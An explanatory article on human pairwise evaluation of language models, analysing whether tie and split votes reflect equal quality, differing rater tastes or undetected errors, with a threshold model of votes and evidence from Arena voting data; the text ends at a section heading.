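# When a tie vote means equal quality, and when raters cannot tell the difference

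## What a tie or a split vote can mean

Pairwise comparison is a method of evaluating AI systems in which a person, called a rater, reads two responses to the same written request (the prompt) and votes for the better one. The two responses are shown side by side and are called a pair. The systems are usually large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a prompt. Raters are paid annotators, volunteers on a public website, or experts in the subject of the prompt.

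When a rater calls two responses a tie, or when raters split evenly between them, the responses may be equally good. The same result can also occur because the raters have different tastes or because they didn't notice that one response is better.

### How raters vote, and where the votes go

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, made the format popular. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes before learning which models they were. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the designers asked for comparisons rather than scores because it is hard to get a large crowd to follow one grading rubric. The designers added two buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", for visitors who are unsure.

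An evaluation tool from NVIDIA lets raters mark a strong or an ordinary preference for either response, call a tie, mark both responses as bad, or skip the comparison. Some projects don't ask raters to compare responses. For HelpSteer2, a dataset analysed in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted one score from the other. Two responses that both score 4 then count as a tie, even if the rater would have picked a favourite when asked.

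The votes have two main uses. Arena feeds them into a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses into a score for each AI model, and publishes the ranking. Only votes on anonymous models count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Developers also use such votes to train reward models, which learn to predict what people will prefer and then guide the training of a chatbot. Ties are handled differently in each case. Rating systems take a draw as a sign of equal ability and move the two scores closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question this practice in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out that the standard method for training reward models accepts only a winner and a loser, so it discards tied pairs.

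"Both are bad" votes should be treated separately from ties. A tie compares the two responses with each other, whereas *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes "both are bad" as an absolute verdict that neither response meets the rater's standard. A rater can choose it even while thinking one response is clearly worse than the other. Raters do seem to use the two options differently. In repeated Arena comparisons of the same two unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat.

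### Ties, splits and two kinds of agreement

A tie vote is one rater's verdict that neither response in a pair is better. A split vote occurs when some raters prefer one response and others prefer the other. Suppose ten raters judge a pair, and a tie counts as half a win for each response. Ten tie votes then give the same average as a five–five split, even though every rater in the split preferred one of the responses.

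Two models can have an even record without any rater being unsure or any two raters disagreeing. On Arena, each visitor writes a new prompt, so most pairs of responses get a single vote, and a 50% win rate summarises thousands of different pairs. One model might win nearly all the coding prompts and the other nearly all the poems. The distinction between a tie and a split vote therefore applies to individual pairs of responses.

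Self-agreement is how often a rater gives the same verdict when shown the same pair again, and inter-rater agreement is how often two raters give the same verdict on the same pair. If one rater always picks the shorter response and another always picks the longer, each has a self-agreement of 100%, but their inter-rater agreement is zero. Two raters who flip coins between A and B will score about 50% on both measures.

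Published datasets mostly report inter-rater agreement, and it is often low. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement. These figures don't show whether the raters hold firm but opposite views or hardly any views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field has taken its questions in the wrong order, and that researchers should find out whether each person has a stable verdict before they combine verdicts from different people.

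### Three readings

Real parity means that two responses are equally good by the standard the comparison is meant to apply. For example, if the standard is correctness and both responses answer 408 when asked for 17 × 24, even an expert rater could not pick a winner. Tang and colleagues suspect that many draws on Arena are of this kind, because both models tend to succeed on easy questions.

Two responses can be at parity even if both are bad. If both answer 398, they are equally wrong, and a developer who reads "parity" as "both fine" has misread the result. Two wrong responses can also differ in quality. One might set out the multiplication properly and make a mistake in the last line, while the other is gibberish. Whether the first is better depends on whether the standard gives credit for method. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models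 from human preferences, that the chosen response in preference data is often only better than the alternative, and that every response may be incorrect.

When raters differ in taste, they see the differences between two responses but consistently value them differently. Suppose a student asks what inflation is. One response takes two sentences. The other opens with a friendly remark, follows the price of a loaf of bread over ten years, and offers to say more. Both are accurate. Some readers prefer the short response and others the long one, and neither group has overlooked anything. Zhang and colleagues give a real example from MultiPref, in which the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. They examined samples of pairs on which raters disagreed and found that length was the most common cause of disagreement in both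 of their datasets.

The word "steadily" matters in that definition, and some evidence supports it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to chatbot responses in late 2023. People showed stable differences in how much they rewarded length, and those who had asked in writing for shorter answers gave length less weight. But with a median of six conversations per person, there were too few data to determine any one individual's taste. It is easier to establish that raters have stable tastes in general than that those tastes produced a particular split vote.

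Whether a preference is a matter of taste also depends on the standard. If the student had asked for at most fifty words, the long response would break the instruction, and a rater who preferred it would be making a mistake by that standard. Vague instructions make it harder to tell taste from mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Such raters can be consistent and still disagree because they are answering different questions. A clearer question would fix that kind of disagreement, but not one that comes from some raters liking long answers and others disliking them.

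Failure to discriminate means that one response is better by the intended standard, but the raters do not detect it. For example, two short programs might each look up a customer by name. The first passes the name to the database as plain data. The second pastes the name into the text of the database command, so an attacker can type a "name" that makes the database run commands of the attacker's choosing. With ordinary names the two programs return identical results, so a rater who tries each of them a few times will call a tie, even though the first is more secure.

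Even experienced raters can call a tie when there is a real difference. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 207 pairs of programs, each made up of a vulnerable program and a repaired version. The labels came from a static analyser, which inspects code without running it. Three developers judged each pair, drawn from a team of 18, nearly all of whom had programmed for more than two years. They marked 73.9% of the pairs as equally secure. Their accuracy was 59.7%, with each tie counted as half correct, which implies that they picked the secure program in about 23% of pairs and the vulnerable one in about 3%. The developers were therefore usually right when they did choose. Several language models chose the secure program more than 97% of the time, so the difference was detectable.

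None of the developers reported low confidence on the security pairs, so their reported confidence could not show that they had missed a difference. Raters who vote for a tie because they cannot tell the difference may feel that they have checked and found nothing, rather than feel unsure.

Besides lacking knowledge, people fail to look for problems they know about. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed professional software engineers and then watched them do security-relevant coding tasks with an AI assistant. None of the engineers put a security requirement in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. The study was small and concerned writing prompts rather than judging pairs, but the same engineers could plausibly overlook the database flaw when asked only which program is better.

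A split vote on a single pair can reflect both a difference in taste and a failure to tell which option is better. Suppose raters are asked which of two programs is more secure. One has a vulnerability and chatty comments, and the other is safe and has no comments. Raters who miss the vulnerability will vote on the comments, some for and some against, and would vote the same way a week later. Their difference in taste is real, but it is about comments, and they split on comments because they couldn't tell which program was more secure.

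### Inattention and forced choice

Two nuisances produce ties and splits of their own, without telling us anything about the responses or about what raters are able to see.

Ties and split votes can come from inattentive raters. Raters who skim, or click just to reach the next screen, add random votes to the count. Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer response A and 30% of all raters click at random between A and B. A's expected share falls to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. That is still a large lead, but a 54% share would fall to 52.8%, which is indistinguishable from an even split with only a hundred votes. Bored raters who press "tie" instead of picking a side can also produce many ties on pairs that have an obvious winner.

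Inattentive raters can vote much like raters who cannot tell two answers apart. Chen and colleagues note in their study of Arena votes that a decline in either attention or the ability to tell answers apart would move the stronger model's share toward one half. The two problems need different remedies, because an inattentive rater would have seen the difference by reading properly. Arena, for a time called LMArena, points out that its voters are unpaid and under no pressure to vote when unsure, and counts this in favour of the quality of its votes. This removes one reason to rush. Arena's researchers also proposed a statistical check that compares a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same match-ups, but it would be unlikely to flag someone who clicks at random between two evenly matched models.

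The other problem is forced choice. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early work on chatbot training that runs from strong preference for A to strong preference for B. The scale has no midpoint, so a rater who sees no difference still has to lean one way. If a hundred such raters choose at random, each response will get about 50 votes, and anything from 40 to 60 would be unremarkable. The result looks just like a split between raters with different tastes, although none of these raters had a preference. Their choices may also be biased, since raters tend to favour longer responses or go by the opening lines, so a forced choice between two equally good responses can produce a "winner".

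Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to a questionnaire dramatically shifts the distribution of answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists interface design as a source of disagreement separate from the annotators. However, it groups annotators' preferences with their errors, the two causes that developers most need to tell apart.

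### Why the question grows, and what hangs on it

When models were weak, one response in a pair often failed obviously, by misreading the prompt or ceasing to make sense halfway through. As models improve, fewer pairs differ so visibly. On many everyday prompts both responses will be good, and any remaining difference may be too small for anyone to care about. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Arena concentrate among closely matched models, though Tang and colleagues found hardly any link between ties and how closely matched the models were.

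Differences can also persist where raters cannot easily check, such as a rare input that crashes a program, an invented citation, or a wrong step deep in a long argument. Checking is slow even for modest tasks. In the code study by Liu and colleagues, which covered correctness and speed as well as security, each developer spent 7.8 minutes on a typical pair and about nine on a security pair. Longer and more specialised work takes longer to check, and few volunteers will spend an hour on one vote. So as models improve, more pairs will tend to be equal in quality, and raters will also tend to miss more of the differences that remain. A rising number of ties could reflect either change.

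What a developer should do about a tie or split vote depends on its cause. If two good responses are equal in quality, the developer can stop collecting votes and choose between the models on price or speed. If raters differ in taste, the developer should let users pick a style, or fit the style to the user, instead of training one assistant toward the style that got a few more votes. If raters missed a real difference, the developer should treat the comparison as unfinished and look for judges or tests that can detect it.

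## Why vote counts alone cannot decide between the readings

A developer can't find out why a comparison came out level just by collecting more votes, because equal quality, opposed tastes and an error that nobody noticed can all produce exactly the same percentages. A small model of how a rater reaches a verdict shows how this happens.

### A model of one vote

A rater reads responses A and B and forms an impression of how much better A is than B. Call this perceived difference D, and write it as a sum:

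D = s·Δ + t + ε

Δ (delta) is the true difference in quality between A and B by the intended standard. It is positive if A is better, negative if B is better, and zero if they are equal. The sensitivity, s, is how strongly the rater's impression responds to Δ. At s = 1 the impression reflects the full difference, and at s = 0 the difference has no effect on it.

The term t is the rater's taste, a steady liking for something the standard does not count, such as length or a friendly tone. A positive t means this taste favours A. The term ε (epsilon) is noise, which changes every time the rater looks, depending on mood, attention and whatever catches the eye. In the model, ε follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

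The rater then turns the impression into a vote using the tie threshold, τ. The vote goes to A if D is above τ, to B if D is below −τ, and is a tie if D is in between. A cautious rater has a large τ. An interface without a tie button forces τ to zero.

Write m for the steady part of the impression, s·Δ + t, and Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Then:

P(A) = Φ((m − τ)/σ)

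P(B) = Φ((−m − τ)/σ)

P(tie) = Φ((τ − m)/σ) − Φ((−τ − m)/σ)

Ties are most likely when m = 0, where their probability is 2Φ(τ/σ) − 1, and they become rarer as |m| grows. If the threshold τ is 0.5σ, a rater calls a tie 38% of the time when m = 0 and 6% when m = 2σ.

### Where the model comes from

The noise term goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the fact that people do not always give the same answer when they compare the same two weights or handwriting samples on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an object makes fluctuates around a typical value, and he used the size of the fluctuation as the unit of measurement.

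Thurstone's law applied to one observer who judges each pair many times. Extending it to a crowd in which each person judges once required assuming that the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of the thing judged. Most votes on chatbots come from crowds of this kind, but raters do have such prejudices, so the model needs t.

Thurstone's observers had to choose one item from each pair. The thesis *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959) added a threshold, so that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls within a band around zero. According to the thesis, a method without ties in effect assumes that judges can perceive every difference, however small. Researchers who run taste tests now use the same model when they offer people a "no difference" option. *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* (Bojesen Christensen,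 Lee and Brockhoff, 2012) describes the model with only two parameters, a perceived difference and a threshold.

Thurstone was measuring excellence as people perceive it, so he had no reason to split the perceived difference into s and Δ. The split is needed when someone asks whether one of two programs is really more secure. The answer doesn't depend on what raters perceive, so the analysis must allow for raters who may judge it wrongly.

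### What the votes determine

The model has five unknowns: s, Δ, t, σ and τ. Votes on one pair yield three percentages. These add up to 100, so only two are independent, which is too few to determine all five unknowns.

The votes determine only m/σ and τ/σ, which are the steady part of the impression and the threshold, each relative to the noise. The *R-companion* (2023) to the taste-test article works through an example with two votes for one sample, two for "no difference" and six for the other sample. Its software estimates the difference and the threshold, which in the notation used here are m = 0.55σ and τ = 0.29σ. Even ten thousand votes in the same proportions would determine only these two ratios.

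Rater sensitivity s and the true difference in quality Δ enter m only as the product s·Δ, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every vote unchanged. The product is zero if there is no true difference (Δ = 0) or if raters cannot detect one at all (s = 0), so both cases give the same data.

Thurstone faced a similar difficulty. If every pair of objects had its own correlation between the two impressions, each new observation would add a new unknown, and the scale could never be computed. He solved this by assuming that the correlation was constant. An analyst of chatbot votes can also make a simplifying assumption, such as setting s to 1 for every rater, but that means assuming that raters never miss a difference.

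### One result, three explanations

Suppose 35% of raters vote for A, 35% vote for B and 30% call a tie. Each row of the table gives a set of values that produces exactly this result.

| Explanation | Δ | s | t | τ/σ | Votes for A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real parity | 0 | any value | 0 | 0.385 | 35 / 30 / 35 |
| Two equal camps | 0 | any value | +0.77σ in one camp, −0.77σ in the other | 0.514 | 60 / 30 / 10 and 10 / 30 / 60, averaging 35 / 30 / 35 |
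| Unnoticed error in B | 2σ | 0 | 0 | 0.385 | 35 / 30 / 35 |

When the two items are equally good, the tie share is 2Φ(τ/σ) − 1. Setting this to 0.30 gives Φ(τ/σ) = 0.65, so τ is about 0.385σ. The other 70% of raters name a winner when there is none because noise alone pushes their impressions past such a low threshold. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, take it as well established that in taste tests, too, a sizable share of people report a preference between two identical samples.

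If the raters form two equal camps, one camp likes what A does, perhaps its length, and votes 60% for A, 30% for a tie and 10% for B. The other camp dislikes it and votes 10/30/60. For the camp that favours A, the 60% share means that (m − τ)/σ = 0.253, and the 10% share for B means that (m + τ)/σ = 1.282. Together, these give a taste m of 0.77σ and a threshold τ of 0.514σ. When the votes are pooled, the camps' opposite preferences cancel and the split is 35/30/35.

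In the last row, B contains a real error, such as an invented citation, and A does not. The gap of 2σ is large enough that a rater with full sensitivity and the same threshold would choose A about 95% of the time. But these raters don't check citations, so their sensitivity to this error is zero and they vote as they would on two equally good responses.

The same figures can arise in other ways. Raters might notice that A is more accurate, which moves their impression half a σ toward A, but also like B's warmer tone, which moves it half a σ back. Then m is zero again, even though the raters detected the difference in quality and would have voted on it if the tone had been the same.

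### What more votes can settle

The margin of error on a 35% share is about nine percentage points either way with 100 votes, and about one point with 10,000. More votes give the developer more precise percentages, but all three explanations predict the same percentages. Each new vote is equally probable under all three, so a developer who began by thinking parity twice as likely as an unnoticed error will still think so after a million votes.

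Having too few votes is a separate problem, which paying for more votes can fix. Wilson Lee calculates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that detecting a lead reliably takes about 2.63/δ² non-tied votes, where δ is the distance between a model's share of those votes and one half. A model that wins 56% of the time has δ = 0.06 and needs about 731 votes. Lee concludes that inconclusive results often come from too small a sample and do not show that the models are equal. This is a good reason not to infer equality from a near-even result with 200 votes. But if raters cannot detect the difference and have no shared taste, δ is zero and no number of votes is enough.

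Even a reliable lead in the votes can have more than one cause. If the true difference is 2σ and the sensitivity is 0.05, their product is 0.1σ, and the threshold from the parity row gives roughly 39% of votes for A, 30% ties and 31% for B. A true difference of 0.1σ and a sensitivity of 1 give the same percentages. By Lee's formula, detecting A's lead would take about 950 votes, not counting ties. The developer would then know that raters lean slightly toward A, but not whether A is trivially better or B has a serious flaw that raters barely notice. Lee treats a larger δ as a sign that a difference is easier to perceive, which is reasonable as long as readers don't take δ as the size of the difference in quality.

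A more detailed voting scale helps less than one might hope. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, reanalysed an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-step scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. Two of the ribbons tied with 13 votes each and four "no preference". Of the 26 secretaries who took a side, 19 had a moderate or strong preference. That could mean there were two groups with opposite preferences, but a model with no such groups, only one average difference for everybody and normal variation around it, also predicted about 19. Agresti had only the totals, not each secretary's ratings, so he could not check whether individual secretaries were consistent in their preferences.

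Records that show who cast each vote can reveal disagreement that the totals hide. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) retells a small experiment in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge made 15 comparisons, and each diet appeared in ten of them. One judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, while the other preferred it in seven. In the pooled votes, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times out of 20, and a standard test found no sign of a difference between them. Nearly all the variation in the data came from the judges' disagreement with each other. The experiment is too small to provide strong evidence about the pork, but it is a real case of opposed preferences disappearing in a total. However, knowing who voted would not have exposed a flaw that both judges missed.

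### What tie models estimate

Statisticians have fitted models with a tie parameter for more than half a century, and some now fit them to chatbot votes. The formulas show why this parameter does not measure how often two chatbots are equally good.

In the Bradley–Terry model each competitor i has a strength π, and i beats j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967 with a parameter κ, which is at least 1:

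P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + κπ_j)

P(tie) = (κ² − 1)π_iπ_j / ((π_i + κπ_j)(κπ_i + π_j))

When κ = 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The logarithm of κ plays the same role as τ. Agresti shows that the same scheme of cut-points on a perceived difference gives the Rao–Kupper model if the noise is logistic and the older threshold model if it is normal.

Davidson took another route in 1970, with a parameter ν that is greater than zero:

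P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j))

P(tie) = ν√(π_iπ_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j))

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) recounts the different motives behind the two models. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a difference must exceed a "threshold of sensory perception" before a judge can name a winner. Davidson wanted to respect the psychologist Duncan Luce's principle that the odds of winning against losing depend only on the two strengths. If A is three times as strong as B, Davidson's model makes A's wins three times as common as its losses, whatever ν is. In the Rao–Kupper model, the odds also depend on κ. But Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results and calls the choice between them a matter of intuitive appeal.

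Both models fit the 35/30/35 result with equal strengths. The Rao–Kupper tie probability is then (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), so κ is about 1.86. Davidson's is ν/(2 + ν), so ν is about 0.86. These values would be the same whether the votes came from real parity, from two camps or from raters who missed an error.

Bradley links the threshold to "discriminatory ability", while *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) describes Davidson's parameter only as a measure of how prevalent ties are, with a value that will vary with the application. The second description is safer because the parameter rises when raters discriminate poorly, but also when more of the responses really are equal or when raters are more cautious. For two responses of equal quality, raising τ from 0.2σ to σ increases the share of ties from 16% to 68% without any change in the responses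 or in what raters perceive.

The same formulas also fit data without raters. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to records of which problems each AI model solved. A tie there means both models got a problem right or both got it wrong. If two models each solve 70% of problems, independently of each other, they tie on 58% of them and κ is about 3.8. That is twice the value in the voting example, but it cannot describe a judge's threshold because there is no judge.

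A single tie parameter for all chatbots is also rather rigid, since some pairs tie more often than others for reasons unrelated to their relative strength. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) therefore gives each pair its own tie threshold. To keep the number of parameters manageable, it computes these thresholds from a smaller set of numbers for individual chatbots, which is why such models are called factored.

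Separate thresholds can fit the observed tie rates more closely than one shared threshold. But a high threshold for two chatbots might mean that both give the same correct answers to easy questions, or that both write code with flaws that raters don't see. In the paper's account of the Rao–Kupper model, a judge calls a tie when unable to distinguish the competitors. A good fit to the votes does not test this interpretation of the threshold.

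The interpretation of a tie matters when developers use ties in training. Direct preference optimization, the method in the 2024 paper on ties, trains a language model on people's choices between responses. In the version with ties, a tie vote pushes the model toward treating the two responses as about equally good. If raters tied a safe program with an unsafe one because they overlooked a security hole, the model learns to treat them alike.

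More detailed data from the judge does not remove the problem either. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) had a language model compare documents and name the features on which they differed. Their statistical model has a separate term for how readily the judge mentions each feature in general, and it treats the absence of a mention as weak evidence that the documents differ little on that feature. This can distinguish a judge that rarely mentions a feature from a small difference between documents, but only if the judge mentions the feature at least some of the time, because otherwise the model has no data to fit. To test whether the method recovered real differences, Arnaudo and colleagues needed documents whose qualities they already knew, so they had 200 cover letters generated with specified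 characteristics, such as years of experience and level of education.

### Which unknown each test supplies

This solution applies to human raters too. To determine whether ties mean equal quality or raters who cannot tell the difference, an evaluator has to fix or change one of the unknowns by some means other than the votes.

Showing the same pair to the same rater again separates taste from noise, because the noise ε changes between showings while the steady part of the impression, s·Δ + t, does not. A rater from one of the two camps tends to repeat the earlier verdict more often than a rater whose vote was mostly noise. Repeats do not separate equal quality from an unnoticed error, because the steady part is zero in both cases.

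When the two texts in a pair are identical, Δ and t are zero, so only the threshold and the noise affect the votes. In the 35/30/35 example, raters would call a tie on 30% of identical pairs if the explanation was parity or an unnoticed error, and on 39% if it was two camps, because the threshold is higher in that case. A developer who found more ties on identical pairs than on the original pair would have reason to suspect two camps. However, reliably detecting a nine-point gap would take around 550 votes on identical pairs and another 550 on the original pair, and raters would have to apply the same threshold to both.

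To measure sensitivity, the evaluator needs pairs with a known Δ. Planted-error pairs, which are identical except for an error added to one response, have a known Δ and also keep t close to zero. If raters still vote 35/30/35 when B contains the planted error, their sensitivity to that kind of error is close to zero, though they may notice other kinds. Tasks with checkable answers show which response is correct, and so give at least the sign of Δ, but the responses usually differ in style as well, so taste can still affect the votes.

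Using expert raters changes s. If B has the unnoticed error from the table and the experts are fully sensitive to it, with the same threshold and noise as the other raters, the votes will shift from 35/30/35 to about 95/4/1. The experts' votes will stay evenly split between A and B if the responses are equally good, or if B's error is one that the experts cannot see either.

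## What voting records show about when ties occur

Before paying for any of these tests, a developer can study existing votes. Large public logs record which models were compared and how each vote went, and some include the prompts and responses. The logs show where ties are common, and some of the patterns fit one explanation for ties better than another.

### Easy and objective prompts

Tang and colleagues analysed three public datasets from Arena, in which each comparison is called a battle. One has 106,000 battles between text models, another has 24,000 between models that search the web, and the third has 30,000 between models that can read images. Roughly 30–40% of the battles in each dataset ended in a draw.

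To find out which prompts produce draws, they sampled 3,000 of the text battles and had a language model, GPT-4.1, rate each prompt from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. They reported the results as risk ratios, which divide the share of draws in one group of battles by the share in a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means draws are equally common in both.

Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty rating of 0 as in the comparison battles, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts with a subjectivity rating of 0 (the most objective). If 35% of the comparison battles end in a draw, 48% of the battles on the easiest prompts do, so visitors still pick a winner about half the time. Most other ratings made no clear difference, but visitors picked a winner more often than usual on the most subjective prompts.

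These results are consistent with ties meaning equal quality, but the evidence is indirect because GPT-4.1 rated the prompts, not the responses. When a rater votes for a tie on an easy prompt, one of the responses could still contain an error that the rater missed.

Hard prompts did not produce extra draws, but raters may still often fail to judge difficult answers. A visitor who can't follow either of two proofs may vote for the one with clearer headings instead of calling a draw.

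### Closely matched models

If a draw means that two models are equally able, draws should be most common between models with similar ratings. Across all 106,000 text battles, Tang and colleagues found that draws were about equally likely at almost every rating gap, with risk ratios close to 1. Draws were slightly rarer only in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, where the ratios were 0.89 to 0.96.

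The appendix on ties in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives contrary evidence from pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes (votes that pick a winner). The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% across those with a margin (δ in the previous section) of 0.10 or less. The correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575, so pairs with a clear favourite tended to have fewer ties.

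The two results can both hold partly because they cover different gaps in strength between models. In Lee's median pair, the stronger model won 82% of the decisive votes. Tang and colleagues seem to have had much closer contests, since the best rating system they tried predicted the winner of only about 62% of the decisive text battles. The threshold model from the previous section predicts that tie rates barely change when contests are that close. With the earlier τ of 0.385σ, the tie rate is 30% for evenly matched models, 29% when the stronger model wins 62% of decisive votes, and 24% when it wins 82%.

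The two studies also seem to count ties differently. Across all Arena battles from May 2023 to August 2024, Chen and colleagues report 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad" votes. The total, 35.7%, is in the middle of the range that Tang and colleagues give for draws, so the draws in Tang and colleagues' study probably include both kinds of vote. Lee's median of 11.4% is probably for ties alone.

"Both are bad" votes are more common between weak models. In the data from Chen and colleagues, they made up 20.4% of votes for the weakest third of model pairs and 14.5% for the strongest third. Counting them as ties can make it harder to see a link between ties and how close the models are.

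The measures of closeness differ too. A rating summarises a model's results against all its opponents, while Lee's margin comes only from the two models' votes against each other, so two models can have the same rating even if one usually beats the other. Lee's tie rates are also averages over hundreds of prompts, so easy and hard prompts largely balance out and differences between model pairs are easier to see. In a single battle, the prompt can matter more than the models' ratings.

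Lee's estimate is also uncertain, because only 34 pairs in the paper's main analysis had enough votes, and six of those had margins of 0.10 or less. Ties fall more steeply than the threshold model predicts. If evenly matched models tie 21% of the time, the predicted tie rate for Lee's median pair is about 16%, but the observed rate was 11.4%. With so few pairs, that gap could be chance.

Tang and colleagues found that similar ratings hardly make a tie more likely, which is the more useful finding for a developer looking at one tied vote. Lee's finding helps with a whole match-up, where a high tie rate suggests that voters have no consistent favourite.

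### Models that write alike

Ties are also more common between models from the same family. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Two versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes and two sizes from the same generation in 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated models. These rates are high enough that they probably include "both are bad" votes.

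Related models tie more often than unrelated ones, and their often being close in strength doesn't fully explain why. Bakshi and colleagues compared pairs with similar score gaps and found that models of different sizes from one generation tied more often than unrelated models at every level of closeness. Versions of the same model did so at three of the four levels where such pairs existed.

Similar wording may partly explain why some pairs of models tie more often. Pairs whose responses shared more distinctive words had higher tie rates, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.43. The pattern also appeared in a separate set of about 136,000 votes from April to July 2025 on 53 newer models.

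Two nearly identical responses are often equally good, so this finding makes equal quality more plausible for related models. But the responses can still differ in an important detail. If two biographies match except that one gives the wrong birth year, a rater who skims them may call a tie.

Raters did notice differences between related models, however. When they picked a winner, they favoured the stronger model more than its overall score would predict. For example, results against other opponents implied that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would beat the 8-billion version in 60.3% of decisive votes, but it won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes. If raters had been guessing, the share would have been closer to 50%.

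Related models share many quirks, so a rater's chance reaction to a quirk affects both responses and cancels out in the comparison. In the threshold model, this reduces the noise, which can produce more ties and also give the stronger model a larger share of decisive votes. Suppose the steady part of the impression favours one model by 0.2σ and τ is 0.385σ. Raters then call a tie 29% of the time and give the stronger model 60% of decisive votes. If the noise shrinks by a factor of 1.37, the study's estimate for two versions of one model, they call a tie 39% of the time and give the stronger model 65% of decisive votes.

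A higher tie rate can therefore come with better discrimination. Bakshi and colleagues think shared noise could explain their data, but they can't rule out other explanations, such as that voters may differ in how much they like features that the related models share.

### The same models over fifteen months

Tie rates on Arena can change because the models change or because the raters do. Chen and colleagues separated these causes by studying models that did not change. They used dated versions that vendors present as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and models with published weights. They excluded product names that can point to a new model after an update.

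This gave them 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They estimated how votes changed over time within each pair, so the results could not shift merely because people saw different pairs as better models arrived.

| Outcome | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
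| One response wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model wins, among decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

The last row is the best check on whether raters were getting worse at telling the models apart. The models stayed the same, so if the prompts stayed similar, the real differences in quality did too. A loss of attention or sensitivity would then have pulled the stronger model's share toward 50%. That share did not change in 2024, and the 95% interval for the total change over 7.4 months runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points.

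A rough calculation with the threshold model suggests that if raters had lost a quarter of their sensitivity in 2024, the stronger model's share would have fallen from 66.5% to about 62.6%, well outside the interval, while the tie rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. The flat tie rate is therefore weak evidence that raters kept their ability to tell responses apart. The stronger model's steady share is better evidence, although the study could have missed a loss of one tenth, which would have lowered the share to about 65%.

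The stronger model's share fell during the early months of voting in 2023, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, before it settled about four to six points below. This fall is hard to interpret because 92% of the votes came in 2024 and the early votes covered a small set of models.

The steady share is also limited as evidence because Chen and colleagues used votes to decide which model was stronger. Their test shows whether voters kept the same ranking, not whether the ranking was right. If voters overlooked invented citations in both January and August, the table would show no change. The growing number of "both are bad" votes also removed some comparisons from the decisive ones. If raters found most of those comparisons hard to judge, removing them could have hidden some decline in raters' ability to tell answers apart.

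#### Why more people chose "both are bad"

Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14 pairs that visitors had judged at least 50 times in both 2023 and 2024. Across these pairs, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Harder prompts didn't explain the trend, which barely changed when the researchers allowed for language, topic, difficulty and length. Even on easy English prompts without a follow-up question, the share rose by 1.30 points a month. Changes to the website didn't explain the trend either.

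The voters themselves seem to have become harder to please. Among 24,508 voter identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. These identifiers come from network addresses, so they only roughly match individual people. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. For each month later that a voter arrived, their first recorded vote on the same pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad".

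Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters raised their standards or looked more closely and found more flaws. The difference matters for judging how sensitive raters are, because closer reading could help them catch errors, while a higher standard alone would not. They suggest testing this with responses that have known flaws.

#### How the drift affects scores

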